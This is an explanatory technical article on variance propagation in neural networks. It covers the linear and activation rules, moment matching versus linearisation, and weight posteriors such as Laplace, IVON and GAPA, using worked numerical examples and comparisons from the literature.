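# Variance propagation for uncertainty estimates in deep networks, and whether it can flag unreliable internal computations

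## What variance propagation computes

Variance propagation estimates the uncertainty of a neural network's output, and of each number inside the network, in a single run. An ordinary network turns an input into a long series of numbers, layer by layer. Variance propagation replaces each number with a mean, which is the central estimate, and a variance, which measures how widely the number would spread if the uncertain quantities behind it took other plausible values. Simple formulas compute each layer's means and variances from those of the previous layer, without random sampling. People usually want such estimates so that a system can abstain when it is too uncertain. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, list disease detection, legal reasoning and visual assistance for blind people as applications where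 this matters.

### Layers, units and output probabilities

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector, and a unit (or neuron) is one position in that list. To compute a unit, the network multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function, which is a fixed curve. With weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and activation function f, the unit's value is

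h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of layers would compute only a weighted sum of its inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and normally produces a single number for each weight.

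A classification network usually ends with a softmax, which exponentiates the final scores and divides each by their total. In *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, Gast and Roth (2018) argue that the results shouldn't be read as confidence, because they compare the classes with one another without showing how certain the network is of the comparison. People tend to read them as confidence because they are positive and add up to one, as probabilities do.

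Suppose a network's score for "tumour" exceeds its score for "no tumour" by 5. The softmax turns that margin into a probability of 0.993. Suppose also that many other settings of the weights would have fitted the training data about as well, and that across those settings the margin follows a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging the probability over that spread gives about 0.83. A single run uses only one set of weights, so it outputs 0.993 however much the margin varies across the other settings. Wieczorek and colleagues describe ordinary networks as systematically overconfident and cite evidence that scale alone does not fix the problem.

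### Mean, variance and covariance

The mean of an uncertain quantity X, written E[X], is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The variance, Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²], is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two quantities, Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])], is positive when X and Y tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when they are independent.

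Nearly everything in variance propagation rests on two rules. The first is that multiplying a quantity by a constant a multiplies its variance by a², while adding a constant changes nothing:

Var(aX + b) = a² Var(X).

The second is that the variances of independent quantities add:

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y).

Because of the square, a weight of 3 multiplies a variance by nine, and so does a weight of −3.

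Take a unit that computes 3X − 2Y before its activation function, where X has variance 0.04 and Y has variance 0.09. If X and Y are independent, the total has variance 9 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.72. If they are not, the sum needs a further term:

Var(aX + bY) = a² Var(X) + b² Var(Y) + 2ab Cov(X, Y).

If the covariance is 0.03 (a correlation of 0.5), the extra term is 2 × 3 × (−2) × 0.03 = −0.36, and the variance drops to 0.36. If the covariance is −0.03, the variance rises to 1.08. Leaving out covariance can therefore make the calculated variance too high or too low, depending partly on the signs of the weights.

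Units in the same layer receive the same inputs, so they are seldom independent. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal example in which A and B are independent but C and D each depend on both. Calculating the variance of anything computed from C and D then requires their covariance. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 variances but a covariance matrix with a million entries, so many methods save memory and computation by keeping only the variances, which is called the diagonal approximation.

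Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018), in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, point out that a standard network can be viewed as propagating only means, and that even these can be wrong because a nonlinear function's average output generally differs from its output at the average input. Their example is a unit that acts as a logical AND. It outputs 0.95 when both inputs are on, 0.05 when only one is, and almost zero when neither is. If each input is independently on with probability one half, the unit's average output over the four equally likely cases is 0.26. A standard network instead feeds the unit the average of each input, 0.5. These add up to 1, the same total as when one input is on, so the unit outputs 0.05.

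A full pass therefore repeats two steps at each layer, as Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) describe in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*. The first step carries the means and variances (and the covariances, in the full version) through the weighted sums. The second treats each sum as Gaussian and computes the mean and variance of the activation function's output, which become the inputs to the next layer. The Gaussian assumption is made for convenience. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, note that computing a network's exact output distribution is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every network.

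### Uncertain inputs and uncertain weights

The rules propagate variance but do not create it, so some has to enter at the start. Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, such as flicker from a cheap camera sensor, and knowing the right model does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data could reduce it. Postels and colleagues attribute epistemic uncertainty to the choice of the model's parameters and regard it as the quantity to watch when a network meets unfamiliar situations.

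The calculation can assign variance to the inputs or to the weights, and the scaling rule covers both. If a weight w is fixed and the input has variance v, their product has variance w²v. If the input x is known exactly and the weight has variance s, the product has variance x²s. Variance in the weights therefore makes the product uncertain even when the input is exact, and more so when the input is large in magnitude.

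Gast and Roth keep the weights fixed, assume that a little Gaussian noise corrupts every input, and describe the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric. Their variances measure how much the output would vary if the pixels did, but do not account for the possibility that training settled on the wrong weights. Accounting for that requires a weight posterior, a probability distribution over the weights after training, and Wieczorek and colleagues start from one. "Uncertainty" in a paper can refer to the effect of input noise or to doubt about the weights, and two methods with almost identical formulas can differ in which one they measure.

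### Monte Carlo sampling as the reference

Monte Carlo sampling is a more direct way to estimate the spread. Each run of the network uses a random set of weights drawn from the weight posterior (or a random noisy copy of the input), and the value of any unit of interest is recorded. After M runs, the average of the recorded values estimates the mean, and their average squared distance from it estimates the variance. This method doesn't assume that the units are Gaussian, and it needs no special treatment of covariance because each run includes the dependencies between units. Kuang and Lin call it the baseline method, and its estimates of the mean and covariance become exact as the number of samples goes to infinity.

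Sampling is slow because fifty samples take fifty runs of the network, and the resulting estimate is still rough. For a Gaussian quantity, a variance estimated from M samples has a typical relative error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is about 47% for ten samples, 20% for fifty and 1% for 20,000. Variance propagation is meant to compute in one pass the value that sampling would approach after a great many runs. Wieczorek and colleagues report that their version takes two to three times as long as an ordinary pass.

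Measurement science similarly uses quick formulas for routine work and checks them with simulation. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), includes a section on validating the standard uncertainty framework with a Monte Carlo method.

### From error propagation to transformers

The quick formula in question is much older than neural networks. Physicists who compute a result C from two independent measurements A and B estimate its variance as

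Var(C) ≈ (∂C/∂A)² Var(A) + (∂C/∂B)² Var(B),

which is the scaling rule and the sum rule together, with slopes in place of constants. Replacing a curve by its tangent in this way is the delta method. One can apply it to a whole network in a single stroke, as Notebooks' *Propagation of Error to the Rescue* (2023) does for models with fitted parameters: take the slope of the prediction with respect to every parameter and combine the slopes with the parameters' covariance matrix. A note added there in February 2026 concedes a difficulty. The derivation assumes that the training loss curves upward in every direction around its minimum, whereas networks have symmetries, meaning changes to the weights that leave the function as it was, and along those directions the loss is flat. Variance propagation in the sense used here goes through the network layer by layer instead, and so yields a variance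 for every unit on the way.

The layerwise formulas go back to *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (Frey and Hinton, 1998; published in *Neural Computation* in 1999). Frey and Hinton worked out the mean and variance of a unit's output under Gaussian input for several kinds of unit, including rectified units, though for sigmoidal units they had only an upper bound on the variance. They used the variances to train models of small images, such as bar patterns and handwritten digits, not to flag mistakes. Training increased a bound on the probability of the training data, which they computed using the variances.

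Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) also used variance propagation for training, in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They gave every weight its own Gaussian, passed means and variances forward to obtain the probability of the correct answer, and then passed gradients backward to update each weight's mean and variance. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018) pursued the same idea in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, because the randomness of Monte Carlo estimates was making such training fragile. To check their formulas, they compared the propagated output distributions with 20,000 samples, before and after training, and judged the agreement excellent. The test used a toy problem of 500 points and a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, which is very small by current standards.

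Gast and Roth's 2018 work had a different motive, closer to the question of unreliable internal computations. In an ordinary network, they wrote, one cannot ask the intermediate layers "how certain they are about the presence of a feature", because any such information is mixed into the activations. Separate variances would at least make it possible to ask. A year later, Postels and colleagues applied error propagation, a method from physics, at test time to networks trained with random noise (usually dropout, which switches units off at random). On a standard dataset of Boston housing prices, their calculation took 0.06 seconds, against 3.47 for sampling, but fit the test data slightly less well.

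This earlier work covered fairly simple architectures. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, November 2024) extended single-pass propagation to transformers and tested it on the image model ViT and the language model GPT-2. In 2026, Wieczorek and colleagues added new propagation rules and a calibration step, and extended the work to models that take images and text together.

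### Fidelity and usefulness

The literature on variance propagation addresses two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the propagated variance matches what sampling would give, and whether that variance predicts error.

With enough computing time, sampling can show whether a propagation method computes the correct variance for a given weight distribution. Wu and colleagues' comparison with 20,000 samples tests this, but it doesn't test whether the variance reflects the network's actual errors. If the weight posterior is too narrow, even a million samples will give a small variance for a wrong answer, and a perfect propagation method will reproduce that variance.

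A variance can also fail the first test and pass the second. Multiplying every output variance by ten ruins the match with sampling but keeps the inputs in the same order from least to most uncertain, and that order may be all that matters for deciding which inputs to pass to a person. The second test therefore needs its own evidence, from cases where the right answer is known. Wieczorek and colleagues ran both kinds of test. For the second, they measured how many visual-reasoning questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate to 0.5%. The method of Li and colleagues answered 8.2%, compared with 8.5% for the mean network, which sets every weight to its posterior mean and ignores the variance. The gap is not meaningful given how much these figures varied between training runs, and the method of Li and colleagues took about twice the computing time.

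Sampling gives a reference variance for a hidden unit just as it does for the output, so the first question applies unchanged to hidden units. The second is harder to apply, because a labelled dataset contains the correct output for each input but not the correct value of any hidden unit.

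## Choosing where the variance comes from

Variance can enter a network through its inputs, its weights, noise used in training, or the activations of a finished network. Suppose a classifier trained on sharp photos of kitchen objects is given a badly blurred photo of a mug, then a sharp photo of an accordion, which belongs to none of its classes. A user would want a warning both times, but variance from a single source may rise for only one of the photos.

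### Noise on the input

In this approach the weights stay fixed and the user assigns a variance to each input value, for instance from a camera sensor's specifications or from repeated measurements of one scene. If every pixel has independent noise of variance σ², the delta method gives a class score f the variance

Var(f) ≈ σ² [(∂f/∂x₁)² + … + (∂f/∂xₙ)²].

With σ = 0.02, the score's standard deviation is 0.2 where its squared slopes sum to 100, and 1 where they sum to 2,500. A large variance means that a measurement error of the assumed size could change the answer.

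It does not mean that the input is unfamiliar. The classifier might call the accordion a toaster, with a score that barely changes when the pixels change slightly, so the variance would be small even though the label is wrong. The blurred mug is a less obvious case, because blurring averages neighbouring pixels and adds no noise. If σ is the same for every photo, blurring raises the variance only if the score is steeper at the blurred image. A user who knows that the photo is blurred can give its pixels more variance, to represent doubt about what a sharp photo would have recorded, but that knowledge has to come from outside the network. Errors from blurring are also correlated between neighbouring pixels, which the formula above ignores.

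The linear approximation can be accurate even for large input perturbations. In *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, Diamzon and Venturi (2025) found that a suitable linearisation agreed closely with Monte Carlo sampling under such perturbations. They studied networks with leaky ReLU activations, which shrink negative totals instead of replacing them with zero, and their test network mapped polynomials to polynomials rather than classifying images. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) seeks exact formulas for networks of fully connected layers.

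Li and colleagues ran the calculation in reverse to find out how much noise the network could tolerate in each pixel. Using a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s, 6s and 8s, they increased the pixel variances while keeping the classification loss low. The network was most sensitive to noise in the middle of the 0s and 8s and in the upper right of the 6s. An extra stroke in those places would turn a 0 or a 6 into an 8, so the sensitivity maps are a plausible description of what the network relies on.

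### Noise injected during training

In the dropout networks of Postels and colleagues, a unit with mean activation a and dropout probability p receives a variance of p(1 − p)a². At p = 0.1, an activation of 2 gives 0.36, an activation of 4 gives 1.44, and a silent unit gives zero. (Libraries that rescale the surviving activations by 1/(1 − p) need the factor p/(1 − p) instead.)

This starting variance depends only on how active the unit is. The weights that follow make the output variance depend on whether the input is familiar. Training penalises predictions that change when units drop out, so it favours weights that compensate for the noise on the training data, for example by spreading a class score across many units. With dropout at p = 0.1, a score of 10 has a variance of 9 if it comes from a single unit, but only 0.09 if 100 units contribute 0.1 each. Training does not encourage such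 compensation on unfamiliar inputs, so their variance may stay large.

Postels and colleagues illustrated this with a network trained on a noisy sine curve for inputs between 0 and 20. The standard deviation of its predictions grew outside that range. The limits of the training data are easy to see with a single input variable, but a photo of an accordion could share enough features with toasters for the same redundancy to keep its variance low.

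The variance also depends on the dropout rate p, which the designer chooses. Changing p from 0.1 to 0.2 in a trained network raises the factor p(1 − p) from 0.09 to 0.16, even though what the network has learned is unchanged. If the network was trained without dropout and the designer adds it only at test time, there is no longer a reason to interpret the variance as epistemic uncertainty. The variance then measures how sensitive the output is to removing units.

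Injected noise is closely related to uncertainty about the weights. *Sampling-free Variational Inference for Neural Networks with Multiplicative Activation Noise* (Schmitt and Roth, 2021) multiplies each activation by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance α, drawn independently for each connection. This is equivalent to giving a weight with mean m a variance of αm². The method learns one α for each input unit, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs 1,000 extra parameters instead of a million. However, all weights leaving a unit then have the same relative uncertainty, so a weight with a mean near zero is treated as almost certain, even if the data barely constrain it.

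### A distribution over the weights

The Laplace approximation obtains a weight posterior from a network that has already been through ordinary training. Near the trained value w*, the loss summed over the training examples is roughly a bowl,

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½h(w − w*)²,

where h is the curvature. Treating exp(−L) as an unnormalised probability turns this bowl into a Gaussian centred on w* with variance 1/h. If the bowl is steep, moving the weight would fit the data much worse, so the variance is small. The usual penalty on large weights acts as a Gaussian prior with some variance γ² and adds 1/γ² to the curvature:

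Var(w) = 1/(h_data + 1/γ²).

With γ² = 1, a weight with a data curvature of 99 has variance 0.01, while a weight that the data do not constrain keeps its prior variance of 1.

With many weights, the covariance matrix is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that one can compute this covariance for a pretrained network. In practice, it replaces the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature, such as the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix uses the training inputs and the network's own predicted probabilities, so labels matter mainly for tuning γ². Tuning on ordinary validation data tends to leave the network overconfident on outliers, according to earlier work cited in *Laplace Redux*. One remedy is to add out-of-distribution examples to the tuning data. How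 strongly the variance reacts to an accordion may therefore depend on whether the tuning data included images from outside the kitchen.

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, instead learn the variances during training, with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). Variational learning looks for a distribution over the weights that gives a low average loss without departing too far from the prior. At each step, IVON draws a weight θ from a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, computes the gradient g of the loss at θ, and estimates the curvature as

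ĥ = g(θ − m)/σ².

To see why this works, take a bowl with curvature h centred on m. The gradient at θ is h(θ − m), so the estimate equals h(θ − m)²/σ², which averages to h. Single estimates are very noisy, so IVON keeps a running average h and sets

σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)),

where δ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and λ is normally the number of training examples. Here h is the curvature of the average loss, and multiplying by λ restores the total. With λ = 50,000 and h + δ = 0.01, σ is about 0.045. As *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (2026) explains, the uncertainty in each direction follows how well the data constrain it.

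The overall scale of the variance depends partly on the user's choice of λ, because the variance is proportional to 1/λ. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) describes λ as an effective data size, which users can raise to stabilise training or lower afterwards to get more varied outputs. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses λ to control exploration in reinforcement learning. Comparing variances between inputs is therefore safer than treating a single variance as an absolute measure of uncertainty.

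IVON needs about as much computation as Adam, a standard optimiser, and Shen and colleagues used it to train a GPT-2 model with 773 million weights from scratch. But it requires training or fine-tuning, and they found that it works poorly with batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) reports that IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs on a network with 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. That paper proposes a rival method and the network is tiny, so the result is weak evidence about large models, but it is a reason to check several training runs.

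A large variance from either posterior means that the input relies on weights that the training data left loosely constrained. The blurred mug may not rely on such weights. Suppose that blurring halves every activation entering the final layer. A weight with variance s contributes x²s to the score's variance, where x is the activation it multiplies, so the contributions from the final-layer weights and from dropout noise on those activations both fall to a quarter. The gaps between class scores also halve, apart from the biases, so the softmax probability drops. The user may still get a warning, but it comes from the mean scores rather than their variances. The accordion raises the variance if it activates weights that kitchen photos seldom used. If it mainly activates the toaster weights, which many photos constrained, the variance can stay low.

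Both posteriors also describe only the weights near one solution. A network with very different weights might fit the training data equally well but classify the accordion as a bread bin, and neither variance would include that disagreement.

The choice of which weights to treat as uncertain also affects the variance of hidden units. A common way to save computation is to apply the Laplace approximation only to the last layer, which leaves every earlier unit with zero variance. Li and colleagues placed their posterior in the last two blocks of an image transformer and the last four of GPT-2, so it gives no information about earlier blocks.

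Adams and Venturi (2026) combine two sources of variance in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, making both the inputs and the weights random. Their networks feed each output back in as the next input, so each later input depends on the same uncertain weights that will process it. Their equations track the resulting covariance.

### What a diagonal Gaussian leaves out

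Most large-scale weight posteriors are diagonal Gaussians, which drop the covariances between weights to save space, just as the diagonal approximation drops those between units. For a network with 25 million weights, the full covariance matrix would have about 625 trillion entries. A diagonal matrix is also trivial to invert.

Dropping the covariances between weights loses information, as in a unit that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ indicates a rim and x₂ a handle. Suppose all 100 training examples had both features (x₁ = x₂ = 1), the target noise has variance 1, and each weight has prior variance 1. The data determine the sum w₁ + w₂ well, but not how it is divided between the two weights. The full posterior therefore gives the weights a strong negative covariance, which the diagonal version omits.

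| Input | Variance with full covariance | Variance with diagonal posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Rim and handle, as in training | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Rim without handle, never seen | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The diagonal posterior doubles the variance on the familiar input and makes it fifty times too small on the unfamiliar one, so the familiar input ends up with the larger variance. Real networks have many overlapping features and don't necessarily fail this badly, but the example shows why correctly propagating a diagonal posterior can still miss an unfamiliar combination.

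A common compromise is KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which keeps correlations between weights in the same layer and drops those between layers. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) uses it because a diagonal posterior cannot represent correlations between weights and the full matrix is intractable for larger networks. Daxberger and colleagues note that David MacKay, who introduced the Laplace approximation to neural networks, advised against diagonal approximations, but that later work found them usable in sufficiently deep networks.

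### Variance on the activations of a frozen network

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) attaches variance to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. Its method, Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), builds on the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A mean function and a kernel define the distribution, and the kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two points are related. Observing the function at some points reduces its variance nearby.

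GAPA first runs the training inputs through the frozen network once. For each input, it caches a vector z of pre-activations from a chosen layer, which are the values that enter the layer's activation function. To save space, it uses k-means clustering to replace the cached vectors with a smaller set of cluster centres.

The next step replaces the activation function φ with a Gaussian process whose prior mean is φ. The method then treats the values of φ at the stored points as observations. These observations match the prior mean exactly, so the posterior mean is also φ everywhere. The network's mean scores therefore do not change, although class probabilities that take the variance into account can change.

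The variance does change. Bergna and colleagues use the kernel

k(z, z′) = c² exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance and c² is the largest possible variance. For a new vector z*, the conditional variance is

σ²(z*) = k(z*, z*) − **k**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**k**.

Here **k** contains the kernel values between z* and the stored points, K contains those among the stored points, and σₙ² is a small constant for numerical stability. If we ignore σₙ² and there is only one stored point, at distance d, the formula reduces to c²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). The variance is zero at the stored point, 22% of its maximum at half a length scale, 63% at one and 98% at two. Beyond two length scales, the variance is nearly the same for an unusual activation and an extremely unusual one.

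GAPA conditions only on the nearest stored points, 50 by default, because using all of them would require solving a large system of equations for each input. Bergna and colleagues prove that using fewer points can never lower the variance, so this shortcut errs towards caution. The proof does not cover the clustering step. A cluster centre is an average, so it could lie in a region that no training input reached, and the variance there would be close to zero.

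The resulting variance measures distance from the training activations in a form that later layers can propagate. It does not express doubt about φ, which is a known function. A large value means the layer is in a state unlike those it reached on the training data, but it cannot show whether the network handles that state correctly. If the classifier often confuses mugs with cups, a new mug whose activations are close to the stored ones still gets a low variance.

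The variance for the two photos depends on the layer. If blurring halves the activations and all the training photos were sharp, the mug's activations may be far from those in the cache, giving it a high variance while its variance from dropout or a weight posterior falls. The accordion also gets a high variance if the layer represents it distinctively, but a low one if earlier layers have mapped it close to the toasters. Bergna and colleagues tested rotated images, not blurred ones, so the mug's high variance is still a prediction from the formula.

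Their settings also mean that the variances can flag an unusual state of the layer but cannot identify which unit is responsible. Each unit has its own c, taken from the spread of its pre-activations, but all units share the same ℓ, and the distance is measured over the whole layer. Apart from the stabilising constant, the variances in that layer therefore rise and fall together in fixed proportions.

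An earlier version, described in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2025), treated the units in the first layer separately, giving each a Gaussian process that depended only on that unit's pre-activation. It can identify a unit with an unusual value, but it misses unusual combinations of individually ordinary values.

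### Matching the source to the question

GAPA suits networks that can't be retrained but whose training inputs are available. Its main drawback is memory use. Storing 100,000 vectors of 3,000 numbers takes about 1.2 gigabytes per layer at four bytes per number. The other sources need less storage, but their training requirements differ.

| Source | Question it addresses | Access to training | Labels | Extra memory |
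|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | Could measurement error change the answer? | None, but the user must supply the noise level | None | Almost none |
| Dropout | Does the answer depend on noise that training did not teach the network to absorb? | The network must have trained with dropout | None beyond the original training | Almost none |
| Laplace approximation | Does the input rely on weights that the data constrain loosely? | Training inputs, after ordinary training | Usually, to tune the prior variance | One number per weight if diagonal, more with KFAC, less for the last layer only |
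| IVON | The same question, with variances learned during training | Full training or fine-tuning | Those the training loss requires | One number per weight |
| GAPA | Is this layer's state far from those seen in training? | One pass over training inputs, with frozen weights | None for classification; regression uses them to learn the noise level | Stored activation vectors for each chosen layer |

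## Carrying variance through linear layers and activation functions

An exact rule gives the variance of a weighted sum of independent quantities, whatever the source of that variance. Carrying variance through the activation function is harder, and methods differ mainly in how they approximate this step.

### The linear rule

Take one term wx of a unit's weighted sum. The weight w has mean m and variance s, the input x has mean μ and variance v, and the two are independent. For independent quantities, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so wx has mean mμ. The same holds for the squares: E[w²x²] = E[w²]E[x²]. Since a variance is the average square minus the squared average, E[w²] = s + m² and E[x²] = v + μ². Therefore

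Var(wx) = (s + m²)(v + μ²) − m²μ² = (s + m²)v + sμ².

If the terms are independent of each other, their variances add. For a pre-activation z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the bias b has variance s_b,

Var(z) = Σᵢ [(sᵢ + mᵢ²)vᵢ + sᵢμᵢ²] + s_b.

Li et al. and Wieczorek et al. use this rule. The rule also covers convolutional layers, which compute weighted sums over small patches of an image.

The term m²v comes from uncertainty in the input and is the only term left if the weight is fixed. The term sμ² comes from uncertainty in the weight and is the only term left if the input is exact. The term sv is nonzero only when both are uncertain, and it is usually small.

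Dropout with rescaling fits the same formula because it acts like a weight with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p), where p is the dropout probability. *Favour* (Ahle, Karimi and Tang, 2023) therefore adds (μ² + v)p/(1 − p) to the variance v of an activation with mean μ. With p = 0.1, an activation with mean 2 and variance 0.5 has variance 1 after dropout.

Consider a unit with two inputs, which have means 1 and 2 and variances 0.1 and 0.2. The weights have means 1 and −0.5, both weights have variance 0.01, and the bias is fixed at −0.1. The pre-activation has mean 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = −0.1, and its variance breaks down as follows.

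| Contribution | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input variance, m²v | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Weight variance, sμ² | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Both together, sv | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Sum | 0.111 | 0.092 | 0.203 |

About three quarters of the variance comes from earlier layers and a quarter from this layer's own weights. The second input has the larger variance but contributes less of the variance from earlier layers, because its weight is half as large. It contributes four times as much as the first input to the variance from this layer's weights, because its mean is twice as large.

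The linear rule requires independence but not Gaussian distributions. A weight is independent of its input if the posterior treats the layers as independent and the network uses each weight only once. Otherwise, the covariance between weight and input changes both the mean and the variance of their product. Li and colleagues drop this covariance because they cannot compute it. The rule also leaves out correlations between the inputs to a sum, which tend to be present.

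The rule needs only three matrix multiplications per layer, compared with one in an ordinary layer. The first computes the means, the second multiplies the input variances by s + m², and the third multiplies the squared input means by s.

### Two ways through an activation function

With the delta method, which uses the tangent at the mean, a pre-activation with mean μ and variance σ² gives an output with

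mean f(μ) and variance f′(μ)²σ².

A ReLU has slope 1 above zero and 0 below, so the delta method passes the mean and variance on unchanged when the mean is positive and sets both to zero when it is negative.

Moment matching instead assumes that the pre-activation is Gaussian and computes the true mean and variance of f under that assumption. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* justifies this assumption in two ways. First, the pre-activation is a sum of many terms, so it should tend towards a Gaussian by the central limit theorem, although this argument is loose because the terms are not fully independent. Second, by the principle of maximum entropy, the Gaussian adds the least further information of all distributions with a given mean and variance.

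For a ReLU, the calculation has a short closed form, which goes back to Frey and Hinton. Write the pre-activation as μ + σZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian with density φ and cumulative probability Φ. The unit is on when Z exceeds −μ/σ, which has probability Φ(μ/σ). Averaging μ + σZ over those cases, and counting the rest as zero, gives the output mean

M = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

The average square over the same cases is (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ). Subtracting M² leaves the variance

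V = σ²Φ(μ/σ) + M(μ − M).

In the example, σ = √0.203 ≈ 0.451 and μ/σ ≈ −0.222, so Φ ≈ 0.412 and φ ≈ 0.389. Moment matching then gives

M ≈ −0.1 × 0.412 + 0.451 × 0.389 ≈ 0.134,

V ≈ 0.203 × 0.412 + 0.134 × (−0.1 − 0.134) ≈ 0.052.

The delta method gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0, because −0.1 lies on the flat side of the ReLU.

### A unit that is nearly switched on

The pre-activation in the example has a standard deviation more than four times the distance from its mean to zero, so the unit is on in about 41% of cases. The delta method treats it as certain to be off. Ahle and colleagues note that linearising a ReLU removes the variance of every unit whose mean is zero or less, and suggest that this may have a useful regularising effect.

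The deletion also affects the next layer. Suppose that layer's weight on this unit has mean 2 and variance 0.01. Under moment matching, the unit adds about 0.21 to the variance of the next sum. Under the delta method it adds nothing, because the unit's output is assigned zero mean and zero variance.

When the mean is just above zero, the delta method overestimates the variance instead. If the bias were +0.1 rather than −0.1, the pre-activation would have mean 0.1 and the same variance of 0.203. The delta method would pass on all of this variance, but the ReLU sets the negative part of the distribution to zero, so the moment-matched variance is only 0.088. Changing the mean from −0.1 to 0.1 therefore raises the delta-method variance from 0 to 0.203, but the moment-matched variance only from 0.052 to 0.088. The table shows the share of the pre-activation variance that remains after the ReLU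 under each method.

| Pre-activation mean, in standard deviations | Delta method | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 0.6% |
| −1 | 0% | 7% |
| −0.22 (the example) | 0% | 26% |
| +0.22 | 100% | 43% |
| +1 | 100% | 75% |
| +2 | 100% | 96% |

The two methods agree when a unit is clearly on or clearly off. Near zero, the delta method's errors partly cancel when a later unit sums many inputs. For example, two units with means of −0.1 and +0.1 have a combined variance of 0.203 under the delta method and 0.140 under moment matching, a much smaller relative error than for either unit alone. An output variance can therefore be accurate enough even when many of the per-unit variances are badly wrong, but this cancellation doesn't help when reading the variance of an individual hidden unit.

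Complete deletion is a peculiarity of functions with a flat stretch. Many transformers use the GELU (Gaussian error linear unit), a smooth relative of the ReLU defined as xΦ(x). Its mean under a Gaussian input is

μΦ(μ/√(1 + σ²)) + σ²/√(1 + σ²) × φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)),

and Kuang and Lin derived a closed form for its variance. With a GELU in place of the ReLU, the example unit has a variance of 0.036 under the delta method and 0.047 under moment matching. The delta method then loses about a quarter of the variance instead of all of it. It also gets the sign of the mean wrong, with −0.046 instead of 0.027.

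### How the errors depend on the input variance

Linearisation can also create variance. Kuang and Lin illustrate this with a sine activation applied to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². The slope of the sine at zero is 1, so the delta method gives an output variance of σ², which grows without limit. The true variance is

(1 − e^(−2σ²))/2,

which tends to one half, because a sine never leaves the range from −1 to 1. At σ² = 0.01 the two agree to within about 1%. At σ² = 1 the delta method gives 1 and the true value is 0.43, and at σ² = 100 it gives 100 instead of 0.5.

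Few networks use sine activations, but the delta method can fail in the same way on the more common sigmoid. The sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. Its slope at zero is 1/4, so for a pre-activation with mean 0 and variance 16, the delta method estimates an output variance of 16 × (1/4)² = 1. The true value is about 0.16.

The tangent also misplaces the mean. For a smooth function and a small variance,

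E[f(X)] ≈ f(μ) + ½f″(μ)σ²,

where f″ measures how sharply the function curves. The delta method omits the second term, so its error shrinks only in proportion to σ². Moment matching includes it. Kuang and Lin prove that the error of moment matching shrinks with the square of the input variance: cutting that variance to a tenth cuts the error of the delta method to about a tenth, and that of moment matching to about a hundredth. They measure error by comparing the averages of smooth test functions under the true and approximate output distributions.

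The result holds through any fixed number of layers, but the constants in the bound depend on the weights and can grow with depth. It assumes that the method keeps the full covariance between units and that the activation function has four bounded derivatives, which rules out ReLU because of its kink at zero.

Kuang and Lin drew one network from each of 36 random families and compared the approximations with simulation. They measured the mismatch with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For large input variances, the median mismatch of linearisation was about 340 times that of moment matching. For small variances, where linearisation should do best, moment matching was still closer to the simulation in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result.

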